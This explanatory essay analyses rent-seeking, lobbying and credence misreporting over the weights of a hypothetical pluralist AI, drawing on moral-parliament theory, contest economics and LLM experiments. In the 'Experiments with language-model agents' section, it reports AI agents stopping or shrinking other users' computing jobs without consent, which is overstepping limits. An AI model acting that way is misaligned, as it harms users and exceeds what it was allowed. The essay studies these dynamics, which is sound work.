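# Rent-seeking over who triggers and controls reweighting in a pluralist AI

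## What a pluralist AI is and why its weights might change

A pluralist AI makes decisions on behalf of several value systems and gives each a share of influence, called its weight. A value system can be a moral theory such as utilitarianism, a religious tradition, or the priorities of a state. Whoever speaks for a value system (a person, a group, a government, or another AI acting as a delegate) is called a party, or bloc. Reweighting means changing the weights after the AI has begun to act. If reweighting is possible, a party can gain by influencing whoever controls it. Economists call this rent-seeking, which means spending resources to win a larger share of something instead of producing more of it.

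Nobody has built a pluralist AI in this full sense. Philosophers have described the design in some detail, and AI researchers have prototyped parts of it. Claims about fights over its weights therefore rest on theorems about simplified models, findings about people and current AI systems, and analogies with institutions that reallocate votes or shares.

Most of the reasoning needs only a small example, in which three blocs, A, B and C, share one AI and hold 50, 30 and 20 of its 100 seats. How much influence a seat gives a bloc depends on how the AI turns weights into decisions.

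### From weights to decisions

The best-known model is the moral parliament, which Bostrom (2009) sketched in *Moral uncertainty* as advice for a person who does not know which moral theory is correct. The person assigns each theory a probability of being true, called a credence. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to its credence, the delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. In Bostrom's example, the person has 10% credence in total utilitarianism (roughly, maximise the sum of happiness) and 90% in egoism. The egoists win on most issues, but the utilitarians can trade away everything else for the issue they care about most, so the person might give part of their income to research on existential risk and otherwise live selfishly.

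Newberry and Ord (2021) give the fullest statement of the model in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. They favour a rule called proportional chances voting, in which each delegate casts one vote on each motion and each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. A bloc with 51 of 100 seats can ignore everyone else under ordinary plurality voting, but under this rule ten delegates can give an option the majority hates a 10% chance of winning. Even a large majority therefore has a reason to offer them a compromise.

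Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Kira has 40% credence in the view that only human welfare counts, 30% in a view that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% in a view that counts all animals, and 20% in a view that forbids eating pork outright. Kira would choose the pie by following the most likely theory, or the linguine by picking the dish most likely to be permissible, at 50%. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly settle on the curry, because sixty delegates want to keep the pie out of the lottery, ten want to keep the clams out, and nobody strongly objects to lentils.

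In the versions by Bostrom and by Newberry and Ord, the delegates believe that a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. This keeps the incentive to compromise and avoids the occasional absurd draw. It works because the delegates are imaginary. Newberry and Ord concede that members of a real parliament would see through the deception in time. Real blocs sharing an AI would too, so they would have to run an actual lottery, and C's favourite would win one in five of the votes on which the blocs reached no compromise.

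Bargaining can also replace the vote. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) give each theory a share of the decision-maker's resources in proportion to credence and let the theories' representatives make deals. In one of their cases, a donor is split equally between a theory that favours more births and one that favours fewer. Without a deal, one representative funds fertility treatment, the other funds contraception, and the effects cancel out. Both theories put some value on malaria nets. On the paper's scale, spending all the money on nets is worth 3 to each theory, while the stand-off is worth 0. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule from economics, selects the option that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without a deal. Here it selects nets, with a product of 3 × 3 = 9. A theory's weight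 affects the bargain because a theory with more of the money loses less if talks fail.

The simplest rule is a weighted sum. The AI scores each option under each value system, multiplies each score by that system's weight, and chooses the option with the highest total. Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler designed an early system of this type in *Automated Parliaments* (2023), with language models as delegates for three schools of ethics, but they tested only the scoring step.

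How much an extra seat matters varies greatly between these rules. Suppose A gains one from B, going from 50 seats to 51. Under majority voting, A no longer needs an ally to win. Under proportional chances, A's option has a 51% chance of being chosen instead of 50%, and under proportional division of resources, A controls 51% of the budget instead of 50%. The weighted sum falls somewhere between. If A gives one option 10 points and its rival 0, while B and C do the reverse, the totals tie at 5.0 each. The extra seat makes them 5.1 and 4.9, so A's option wins. When the totals are far apart, the extra seat doesn't change the outcome. A rule with sharp thresholds therefore gives the parties more reason to fight over the seats near the threshold.

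### The question the parliament leaves open

All of this presupposes that the weights already exist. Newberry and Ord openly say that, like other writers on moral uncertainty, they take the credences as given. They therefore don't have to explain where the parliament came from, and they partly avoid the question of when "moral elections are held". They assume that a parliament is already sitting whenever a hard choice arises, and leave the questions of when to convene it and when to repeal its policies to later work.

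The omission matters little for Kira. If a good argument about pain in clams moves ten points of credence from the human-only view to the all-animal view, the all-animal view gains seats from the human-only view, and no one loses anything.

The omission matters more when the seats belong to people. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) treat a credence as the proportion of a group that endorses a theory, so if a population is evenly split between two theories, each gets a credence of 0.5. Other researchers who use moral uncertainty to combine the values of social groups do much the same. The arithmetic still works, but reweighting is no longer innocuous, because it now takes influence from some people and gives it to others, and those who stand to lose influence can anticipate the loss.

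### Why the weights might need to move

Fixing the weights permanently would avoid the problem. The main objection is that the founders may get them wrong. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, complained that people who proposed moral principles for AI never asked what would happen if the principles were mistaken, and included no escape clause. He noted that racial segregation on buses had recently seemed normal, and asked which present customs would later look as bad. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, imagines that the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, the workshop that gave the field of AI its name, had succeeded in building AI and aligned it to the values of its day. If that system had come into wide use, it would still be enforcing those values now.

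Freedman's remedy is a prototype that uses a jury whose membership changes over time. The jury consists of small models, each trained to score answers as one particular person would. They rank a language model's candidate answers, and a voting rule picks the winner. Later, a new group of people answers a short set of questions, and models of them join the jury. Freedman tested this only with simulated people. The sixteenth-century cohort was 75% traditionalist and the twenty-first-century cohort was 70% progressive. The make-up of the jury could substantially change the result.

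New constituencies raise a different difficulty, because they may have had no representation when the founders set the weights. (A constituency is the people or other beings a party says it represents.) Yudkowsky gives the example of chimpanzees. His design starts with the humans alive today and lets the majority of their idealised wishes decide whether to extend citizenship further. Under any such rule, the existing members decide how much weight newcomers get, and that weight would come out of their own share.

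Szabo and Modgil would have weights vary with the situation as well. They imagine a firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. It can save either one unconscious patient or a room full of scarce insulin. The case for the insulin depends on a forecast about the blockade that the robot lacks the time and computing power to make well, so they multiply the utilitarian view's weight on that option by 0.1. This is sensible for the robot, but it shows how much a judgement of reliability can shift power. If someone applied the same factor to bloc A's 50 seats and rescaled the total to 100, A would be left with about 9.

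The strongest argument for changing the weights over time is a theorem in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017). It concerns two players who build one machine to act for both, but who want different things and disagree about the facts. Critch proves that any Pareto optimal policy, meaning one that cannot be improved for one player without making the other worse off, must shift priority over time toward the player whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes.

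His example is a robot that divides a cake. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the robot's camera will give the cake a red tint, and Bob is 90% sure that the tint will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when the tint is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is more than the 20 each gets from an even split. Any policy that a machine with fixed weights can follow is worse than this one for at least one of them.

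The AI multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what happened, then rescales the weights. Critch says that the result extends beyond two players. If A, B and C had given probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 to an event that then happened, their weights of 50, 30 and 20 would become roughly 26, 32 and 42. The theorem assumes that the parties know one another's beliefs and still disagree. If they share the same beliefs, the weights don't change. The theorem doesn't support calling a committee to reconsider the weights, because the parties agree on the whole schedule of shifts before the AI starts.

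### Something to fight over

Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. One of his design aims was to "avoid creating a motive for modern-day humans to fight over the initial dynamic", the procedure with which the AI starts working out what humanity would want. He pursued that aim with a test of impartiality. Someone who thinks he should own the world cannot usefully advise a programmer to hand it to him, because the programmer will strike out his name before reading the advice, and only advice that anyone could give to anyone will remain. Yudkowsky argued that even terrorist programmers, if they feared their own errors, would tell an unbeliever to count all of humanity, since they could not get him to count only Muslims. He wrote that he did not know whether several such cautious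 projects would still find something to fight over.

Yudkowsky's design allows revision, even of its basic rules, but the revisions follow from what people would want on fuller reflection. If an AI could compute that correctly, lobbying would be pointless. But the reviewers of a pluralist AI with declared weights have to rely on what the parties report, submit and vote for, and the parties can work to change all of these. The motive to fight for influence, which Yudkowsky wanted to remove at the start, would therefore return at every review.

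The parties might not wait for a review. In *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant described a problem that two workshops had failed to solve. An AI governed by a vote among value systems may consider building a successor that represents only some of them, and every system that would be included has a reason to vote yes. In the running example, A and B have 80 votes between them. They could drop C and divide its seats in proportion, which would give A 62.5 and B 37.5. But B has reason to hesitate, because under majority voting A could then drop B. Another participant suggested that delegates might all promise in advance to reject such proposals, but doubted that every delegate would agree if it had a chance to lock out its rivals first.

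Permanent weights would prevent these later fights but raise the stakes of the first one, because its outcome would last. Revisable weights lower the stakes of each fight but lead to more of them. Which arrangement wastes more depends on how much the parties spend on each fight, a question that economic models of contests address.

### Four powers

"Control over reweighting" covers several powers that different people can hold: opening a review, supplying the evidence, deciding on the new weights, and setting the date they take effect. Suppose a new argument has convinced most informed people that C deserves 25 seats, with the extra five coming from A. If A controls the trigger (the event, date or vote that opens a review), it can prevent the argument from being considered. If A is the only source of some crucial data, it can withhold the data so that reviewers find the case unproven. A could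 equally block the change by influencing the review body, the people who set or recommend new weights. If all of this fails but A can delay the change for four years, it keeps five seats for that time, or 20 seat-years, which equals C's entire current delegation for one year.

Existing designs distribute these powers very unevenly. In Critch's scheme, nobody holds any of them once the machine is running, because its own observations are the evidence, a formula sets the new weights, and they apply at once. A party can still influence only the beliefs and wishes it declares at the start, and Critch lists honest declaration among the problems he has not solved. In Freedman's prototype, whoever runs the system holds all four powers, from judging that enough time has passed to deciding when the new jurors count, which is harmless in a demonstration with simulated voters.

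### Honest argument and rent-seeking

An attempt to gain weight is not always rent-seeking, even when it is self-interested. If C pays for research that really does strengthen the case for its values, and gains five seats as a result, C has profited and the weights are also more accurate. By contrast, if B spends three units of money courting the review body and A spends three units undoing the effect, the seats end up where they began and six units are gone.

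A workable test is whether the party would have handed over the same material had it pointed the other way. Parties can fail this test in many ways without saying anything false. C, for example, might fund ten studies and publish only the three that favour it. People can also misreport outright, including in the training of present-day AI systems. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a formal result that people whose ratings train a model can have an incentive to misstate their preferences once they understand how the developer combines the ratings. The result does not establish how often raters act on that incentive. A review body would face the same difficulty with C, because it could not tell from the three published studies that seven others existed.

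## How much the parties spend on a fight over weight

Economists have studied this kind of waste since 1967, when Gordon Tullock argued that they were underestimating the cost of tariffs, monopolies and theft. He argued that people spend real resources on obtaining transfers and on preventing them, as when burglars buy tools and householders buy locks. The usual view left out this spending because it treated a monopolist's extra profit as a mere transfer from its customers. Anne Krueger named rent-seeking in a 1974 article on firms competing for import licences. In 1980 Tullock added a simple model of how much the competitors spend, and much of the later work builds on it.

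### The contest model

The model works like a raffle in which every unit of spending buys one ticket. Suppose a party spends x while its rivals together spend Y. Its chance of winning is x / (x + Y), and if the prize is worth V to it, its expected profit is

V × x / (x + Y) − x

One more unit of spending costs 1 and raises the party's expected winnings by V × Y / (x + Y)². The party should keep spending until that gain has fallen to 1. If n identical parties all reason this way and spend the same amount, then Y = (n − 1)x, and solving for x gives

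x = V(n − 1) / n²

Together the n parties spend n times what each one spends, or V(n − 1) / n, where V is the value of the prize. These spending levels are a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no party can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Sheremeta notes in *Behavior in Contests* (2014) that the contest has no other equilibrium. The fraction (n − 1) / n is the dissipation rate, the share of the prize's value that the parties together spend trying to win it.

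Suppose a review will reassign ten of the pluralist AI's seats. The seats are worth 100 units to whoever gets them, and blocs A, B and C are equally good at lobbying. Each bloc spends 100 × 2 / 9 = 22.2 units, or 66.7 in total. On average each wins a third of the prize, or 33.3, for a profit of 11.1. If all three had spent a tenth as much, their chances would have been the same and each would have made 31.1. But no bloc gains by cutting back alone, because reducing its spending from 22.2 to 21.2 saves 1 unit and loses slightly more than 1 in expected winnings.

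A review body might instead divide the ten seats among the blocs in proportion to what each spent, which economists call a share contest. For parties that care only about their average gain, the calculation is the same as when a single winner takes all ten.

### What raises and lowers the total

The total the parties spend depends heavily on who is competing and on how much their spending affects the outcome. Every contest in this table has a prize of 100.

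| Contest | Each party spends | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal parties | 25 | 50 |
| Three equal parties | 22.2 | 66.7 |
| Ten equal parties | 9 | 90 |
| Three equal parties, spending less decisive (r = 0.5) | 11.1 | 33.3 |
| Three equal parties, spending more decisive (r = 1.5) | 33.3 | 100 |
| Two parties, one of which values the prize at only 25 | 16 and 4 | 20 |
| Three blocs of ten members who each decide alone | 2.2 per bloc | 6.7 |

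As the number of parties grows, each one spends less, but their total spending approaches the full value of the prize. Fights over weight can therefore waste more when an AI serves many value systems than when it serves two.

The exponent r measures how decisive spending is. A party's chance of winning is its spending raised to the power r, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all parties. A low r might describe reviewers who rely mainly on evidence that money can't affect. Total spending is then r × V(n − 1) / n, a formula that *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) gives in an equivalent form for r up to 1. With three parties, the formula holds up to r = 1.5, where total spending equals the value of the prize. In the extreme case, the all-pay auction, the highest spender always wins, and equal contestants again spend the prize's full value on average. *Experimental Research on Contests*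 (Sheremeta, 2018) cites several experiments in which people spent less when chance played a larger part. Assigning some review seats by lot would reduce spending in the same way, but it would also make the weights less accurate.

Inequality between the parties reduces spending too. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula for two contestants who value the prize differently. By that formula, if A values the ten seats at 100 and B values them at 25, A spends 16 and B spends 4, for a total of 20. If both valued the seats at 62.5, the average of those two values, they would spend 31.25 in total. The weaker side spends less because it will probably lose, and the stronger side then needs to spend less to beat it. Economists call this the discouragement effect, and it appears in many of the experiments that Sheremeta reviews.

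The same effect limits waste in fights that last several rounds. Suppose two equal parties compete in a best-of-three contest for a prize of 100. They spend 32.8 in total on the first round but only 18.8 on the second, because the party that lost the first now has little prospect of winning the prize. They spend 64 on average over the whole contest, against 50 in a single round. Deng and colleagues prove that when leads accumulate like this, total spending stays well short of the full prize however long the contest is. If the party that is behind can always overturn the lead, and the leader still has reason to fight, spending can approach the entire prize. Their theorem concerns a series of battles for one final prize, so it applies to weights only by analogy. Still, it suggests that parties would spend heavily on a series of reviews if each could easily undo the last. Making gains hard to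 reverse would reduce spending, but partly by letting one bloc stay ahead.

So far each bloc has acted like a single person. If a bloc's seats benefit all its supporters, each supporter has a reason to leave the lobbying to the others. Suppose each bloc has ten members who share the benefit equally and decide separately what to contribute. Each then weighs a contribution against a tenth of the prize, and total spending falls from 66.7 to 6.7. Laboratory evidence mostly contradicts Mancur Olson's 1965 argument that free-riding puts large groups at a disadvantage. According to Sheremeta, groups overspend even more than individuals do, and larger groups tend to beat smaller ones even where the theory implies the reverse. A bloc could also avoid free-riding by collecting dues, or by giving one AI delegate a budget and telling it to win.

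### What a seat is worth

A seat is valuable only because of the decisions it affects, so its value is the sum of what it is worth on each one. Under proportional chances voting, an extra seat here adds one percentage point to a bloc's chance of winning a decision. If winning a typical decision is worth 20 units to the bloc, the seat is worth 0.2 units per decision. If the AI makes 50 contested decisions before the next review, the seat is worth 10 units and ten seats are worth 100, as in the example above.

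If the weights last for 500 decisions instead, the same ten seats are worth 1,000, and three equal blocs will spend 667 on them. In this simple model, the blocs would also spend a total of 667 on ten separate fights over 50 decisions each, so any argument for long or short intervals between reviews must depend on factors the model leaves out.

Under majority voting, A's 51st seat is worth far more. If A would otherwise get its way on only half the decisions, the seat is worth 10 units per decision, or 500 over all 50.

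### What people spend in experiments

Real people usually spend more than the equilibrium amount. Millner and Pratt ran the first laboratory version of the contest in 1989. Pairs of participants competed for $8 and spent an average of $2.24 each, 12% more than the $2 equilibrium. Later experiments mostly found a larger excess. Sheremeta gives a median of 72% across 30 lottery-contest experiments (the 2018 review calls the same figure an average). That excess would raise the three blocs' total from 66.7 to about 115, which is more than the seats are worth. In some experiments, participants lost money on average.

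Several explanations have some support. Many people like winning for its own sake. In one experiment that Sheremeta describes, groups of four competed repeatedly for a prize of 120 and were then asked what they would spend on a prize of zero. More than 40% spent something, and those who spent more on the worthless prize also tended to spend more on the real one. Some people want to finish ahead of the others, and another team classified 67% of its participants as status-seekers.

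People also make mistakes, and most of these experiments leave more room to err upwards than downwards. Sheremeta tested this with a contest whose equilibrium spending was 22.5. Participants spent an average of 29.3 when they could spend up to 60, and 21.0 when the limit was 40.

Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, model contestants who overestimate how effective their own spending is. They prove that this overconfidence lowers spending when there are two contestants, because each thinks it has nearly won. With more contestants it can raise spending, and it also attracts more entrants. If three equal blocs each think their spending is one and a half times as effective as it is, total spending rises from 66.7 to 73.5. But in the simple raffle with three blocs, no degree of overconfidence raises the total above 75, so it can't account for a total of 115.

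How much contestants spend depends heavily on what they know about one another. Fallucchi, Renner and Sefton (2013), in *Information feedback and contest structure in rent-seeking games*, ran almost the same contest as the worked example, with three contestants, a prize of 1,000 points and equilibrium spending of 222 each. Groups of students played it 60 times. In some groups one player won the whole prize, and in others the players divided it in proportion to their spending. After each round, players in some groups saw only their own results, while players in others also saw what their rivals had spent and earned. Average spending over the last 30 rounds, as a percentage of equilibrium, was as follows:

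| | Saw own results only | Also saw rivals' spending and earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 166% | 113% |
| Proportional shares | 98% | 119% |

In a share contest, the biggest spender earns the most as long as total spending stays below the value of the prize. Participants who could see that the biggest spenders earned the most tended to copy them. In the winner-take-all version, participants who saw what their rivals had spent could work out their own best response, and they spent less.

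Dividing seats is closer to the share contest. On this evidence, spending might be nearer the equilibrium than the 72% figure suggests, and making every bloc publish its lobbying budget might increase spending. Publication looks more useful where a review decides a single crucial seat, but the blocs might not volunteer the information. When Fallucchi and colleagues let participants in a winner-take-all contest choose between public and private spending, the participants kept most of it private and spent about as much as people who could not see their rivals' spending.

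### Why real lobbying looks small

Outside the laboratory, interest groups often seem to spend too little on lobbying, given how valuable the favours they seek are. Tullock himself wondered why, and economists now call this the Tullock paradox. If three blocs fighting over 100 units spent only one or two, rent-seeking would be a minor concern.

Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2020), in *Rent dissipation in share contests*, list several earlier explanations, including risk aversion, differences in how much the contestants value the prize, and uncertainty about how many rivals there are. Their own explanation is diminishing marginal utility: the more of something a party has, the less it values a little more. With Z as the size of the prize, the dissipation rate in a share contest becomes

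(n − 1) / n × v′(Z / n)

where v′(Z / n) is the value of a small extra amount to a contestant who already has an equal share. If the prize is small, this value can be high enough for the contestants to spend more than the prize. If the prize is large, they spend only a small part of it. For example, if a party's benefit grows with the square root of its share, a prize 100 times as large attracts only ten times as much spending. This would explain both why students overspend on small laboratory prizes and why firms seem to underspend on large ones. It can't be the whole explanation for the students, because their spending also depended on what they could see of their rivals.

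How far this applies to weights depends on what the blocs want. A state that mainly wants protection for its own citizens may care a lot about its first few seats and much less about the rest. A total utilitarian bloc counts every additional happy life equally, so its desire for more influence need not diminish as it gains seats. Under majority voting, the value of a seat jumps at the threshold, which is the opposite of what Dickson and colleagues assume. Figures for lobbying money also leave out the working hours that people inside an organisation spend trying to influence its decisions. The Tullock paradox is a reason to doubt the largest estimates, but a weaker one for weights than for farm subsidies.

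### Whether AI delegates would settle

One objection is that capable AI delegates would foresee the waste and avoid it, because A, B and C would each gain 33.3 instead of 11.1 if they divided the ten seats equally.

Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013), in *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict*, tested this idea with people. One of two players could offer the other a payment to stay out of a contest for a prize of 60. In equilibrium, each would spend 15 on a fight and expect a profit of 15. If acceptance is binding, the first player should offer 15 and the second should accept, so neither spends anything on fighting. If the second player can take the money and still fight, doing so is more profitable, so the first player should offer nothing.

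The participants were less cooperative than this with binding offers, which about 30% of them rejected, and more cooperative with non-binding ones. Non-binding offers should have been useless, but they still reduced the losses, mostly because people who went on to fight spent less. Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (2013), in *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, likewise found that people often respected the outcome of a settlement procedure they were free to ignore. Some of this restraint may come from ordinary human decency, so a delegate instructed to maximise its bloc's seats might not show it.

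According to *Resolving Conflict by a Random Device*, two contestants of similar strength should agree to toss a coin for the prize, but a much stronger one will prefer to fight. In the raffle model, the stronger side prefers to fight once its spending counts for about 2.4 times as much as the other's. An uneven split can still be better for both sides than fighting. If A's spending counts three times as much as B's, a fight over 100 units is worth 56 to A and 6 to B, less than each would get from a 70:30 split.

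But each side has to know how strong the other is to find that division. A bloc knows more than its rivals about its own resources, its unpublished evidence and how much it wants the seats, and it can gain by exaggerating all of these. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each privately know what an item is worth to them, no bargaining procedure can in general secure every worthwhile deal without outside money. More intelligent bargainers would still face this obstacle, because it comes from their incentive to conceal what they know.

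AI negotiators usually reach agreement, but slowly. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in which only the buyer had private information about demand. The models agreed in 98.9% of cases, but they took almost three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark. When delay carried a penalty, it destroyed 21–34% of the achievable gains, much less than the two-thirds that three equal blocs lose by fighting. The comparison makes settling weights look better than it is, because these agents were arranging a sale and neither could take the goods by outspending the other. A bloc that dislikes the offered division can still fight for its seats.

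Making an agreement last is the harder problem. Suppose the three blocs promise to stop lobbying, and A and C spend only 1 unit each. B's best reply is to spend about 12, which gives it an 86% chance of winning the whole prize. If the others can't see what B spends, they may not know why they lost. The pluralist AI might enforce the agreement, but it would need a way to detect hidden lobbying, and the blocs would have to trust that nobody could later change its instructions.

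### Experiments with language-model agents

Repeated dealings can sometimes replace enforcement. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had copies of Google's Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource, with the same payoffs as a Tullock share contest. When the prompt told each agent to consider only the current round, bids settled at the Nash equilibrium. The researchers then gave the agents ten rounds and a prompt explaining that everyone would gain if all bids fell. In one run, two agents who each valued the resource at 2 cut their bids from the equilibrium of 0.5 to 0.1 and 0.2.

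That prompt produced much of the cooperation, since it also advised the agents to signal cooperation and to punish anyone who took advantage. Cooperation failed when several agents could see only the total of all the bids and not each other's individual bids, which is roughly the position of blocs that lobby in private. In a related game in which firms choose how much to produce, agents stopped cooperating in the final round and when one of them had much more to gain than the other.

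Language models may avoid some human overspending. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, reviewed fifteen studies that compared models with people in strategic games and found that the models were generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to Nash equilibrium. None of the studies covered Tullock contests or all-pay auctions, so the 72% figure has no direct counterpart for AI. The nearest hint comes from auctions, where Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, found that a reasoning model bid almost exactly at equilibrium when each bidder knew its own valuation. However, *Not Yet* (2026) reports that people outperformed language models in a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing a budget among several battlefields, though newer models have appeared since then. Even perfect equilibrium play would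 not remove the basic spending, because fully rational contestants spend the 66.7 units in the worked example.

The most relevant test of separate delegates is *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026). It compared a single agent serving several users, which it calls a coordinator, with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Only some teams could exchange messages. The 77 scenarios covered four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers sharing a queue for software changes, patients competing for clinic appointments, and groups arranging a joint order or booking. The study used up to five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The requests conflicted but left room for useful compromises.

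Teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. The gap was widest for the computing budget, where four to sixteen researchers wanted more than the budget could supply. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, compared with 30% for teams that could communicate and 7% for teams that could not. For the software queue, the coordinator reached 92% and communicating teams reached 81%. In the group bookings, the coordinator met one user's special request about twice as often as the teams.

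Much of the loss came from inaction and poor timing. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of GPT-5.6 agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25%. In the group bookings, agents often completed the order before reading the message that contained the request. There was also some open conflict, with GPT and Qwen agents stopping or shrinking other users' computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did so. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, so taking resources from another user was not always wasteful for the group.

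None of these agents could lobby for a larger permanent share, so the experiment does not measure rent-seeking, but it weakens the assumption that capable delegates will find a good compromise whenever one exists. Some of the failures were easy to fix. Blocking the checkout until an agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the failed Opus 5 bookings, compared with 46% when the researchers just ran them again. For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent with instructions to rank jobs by value, and teams of four and eight then outperformed the coordinator. Such a lead needs a ranking that everyone accepts. In a pluralist AI, ranking the blocs' requests amounts to setting their weights, so the blocs would have the same reason to fight over the lead's instructions as over the seats.

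## Misreporting credences to gain weight

Lobbying costs money, but a party can also try to gain weight simply by lying about what it believes. In a moral parliament, a theory's seats depend on people's credence in it. A review body cannot observe credences, so it has to ask the parties for them, and the parties know it will use their answers to allocate seats.

### Averaging and the median

The obvious way to combine the reported credences is to average them. Suppose an AI serves two value systems, X and Y, which share 100 seats, and three parties each report a credence in X. Their true credences are 20%, 40% and 90%, and each party wants X to have the matching number of seats. If all three report honestly, X gets (20 + 40 + 90) / 3 = 50 seats.

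But each party can pull the average towards the number it wants. The party that wants 90 reports 100, and the party that wants 20 reports 0. The party that wants 40 now has to lie too, because an honest report would give X 46.7 seats. It reports 20, and X gets (0 + 20 + 100) / 3 = 40. No party can then do better by changing its report.

*Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) cites a proof that this pattern is general. With two options and parties that all want different things, averaging has exactly one equilibrium, in which at most one party reports anything other than 0 or 100. The outcome of 40 seats is reasonable enough, but the reports are almost useless as evidence of the parties' credences, because a party with 5% credence in X and a party with 35% would both report 0.

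People exaggerate in this way when they can see how. Puppe and Rollmann had groups of five participants divide a budget among three projects. When the votes were averaged, participants mostly voted for extremes if the best strategy was easy to identify, and they used the best strategy less often if it was hard to work out.

Using the median, the middle report when all are put in order, removes the incentive to misreport. With honest reports of 20, 40 and 90, X gets 40 seats. If the party that wants 20 reported 0 instead, the median would still be 40, and if it reported more than 40, the median would move further from 20. Similarly, the party that wants 90 can't raise the median by reporting a different number, and the party that wants 40 already has what it wants.

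A rule is strategyproof if no party can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the median is strategyproof if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each party has an ideal number and likes an outcome less the further it is from that ideal on either side.

Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, also give a democratic argument for the median, which is the only value that one majority considers not too high and another majority considers not too low. The median can also be accurate. When about 800 visitors to an English fair guessed the weight of an ox, the median guess was 1,207 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. But the median ignores how far away the other reports are. If new arguments lowered the third party's credence in X from 90% to 45%, X would still have 40 seats.

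Preferences over seats may not always be single-peaked. A party might want X to have 60 seats but prefer 20 to 40, because 40 would be just enough to unite everyone else against X. If the other two parties report 20 and 40, an honest report of 60 gives X 40 seats, while a false report of 20 gives it 20, which this party prefers. But if the others had reported 40 and 70, the same lie would have given X 40 seats instead of a majority of 60. According to *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026), when the number of voters n is odd, a voter must know at least (n + 1) / 2 of the other reports to manipulate the median safely. With three parties, that means both of the others. Keeping the reports secret until all are in would therefore protect the median well, as long as the parties didn't share them privately.

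### Three or more value systems

Medians run into trouble when there are three or more value systems, because the results may not add up to 100. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, give an example that converts easily into seats:

| | X | Y | Z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 wants | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Party 2 wants | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
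| Party 3 wants | 90 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Median | 50 | 50 | 10 | 110 |
| Moving phantoms | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |

The simplest repair is to scale the medians up or down until they add up to the total, but the parties can then manipulate the scaling. In an example from Puppe and Rollmann, five voters divide 100 units among three projects, and one of them wants 20, 20 and 60. Honest reports produce medians of 10, 10 and 60, which scale up to 12.5, 12.5 and 75. If this voter reports 35, 35 and 30, the medians become 10, 10 and 30, which scale up to the 20, 20 and 60 the voter wants.

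No participant in the experiment managed to exploit such an opportunity. Participants voted honestly more often than under averaging, though not always, and the scaled median left them better off overall. A scaled median might therefore be adequate for human committees. The experiment is weaker evidence about AI delegates, because they could search through thousands of possible reports.

Freeman and colleagues found a strategyproof repair. Their rule adds dummy reports, called phantoms, to the real ones. With n parties, each value system gets n + 1 phantoms. The phantoms all start at 0 and rise together, pushing the medians up, until the medians add up to 100.

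In the version that treats minorities most fairly, the phantoms stay evenly spaced, so with three parties they are at 0, t, 2t and 3t. When t is 10, the medians in the example are 20, 20 and 10, which total only 50. When t reaches 20, the seven numbers for X are 0, 0, 20, 40, 50, 60 and 90, so X gets the median, 40. Y also gets 40 and Z gets 20, so the total is 100 and the phantoms stop.

Freeman and colleagues prove that a party can't gain by lying to influence where the phantoms stop, assuming that each party judges an outcome by its distance from the party's ideal. That distance is the number of seats by which each value system is too high or too low, added together. While the phantoms stand still, a lie can only leave each median where it is or push it away from what the party wants. The phantoms then have to move to restore the total, which may bring the result back towards the party's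 ideal, but never by more than the lie had pushed it away.

Party 1, for example, is 40 + 10 + 30 = 80 away from its ideal. If it claimed to want all 100 seats for Z, the phantoms would stop at t = 25 and the result would be 50, 25 and 25. Z would gain five seats, but Party 1 would end up 100 away from its ideal instead of 80.

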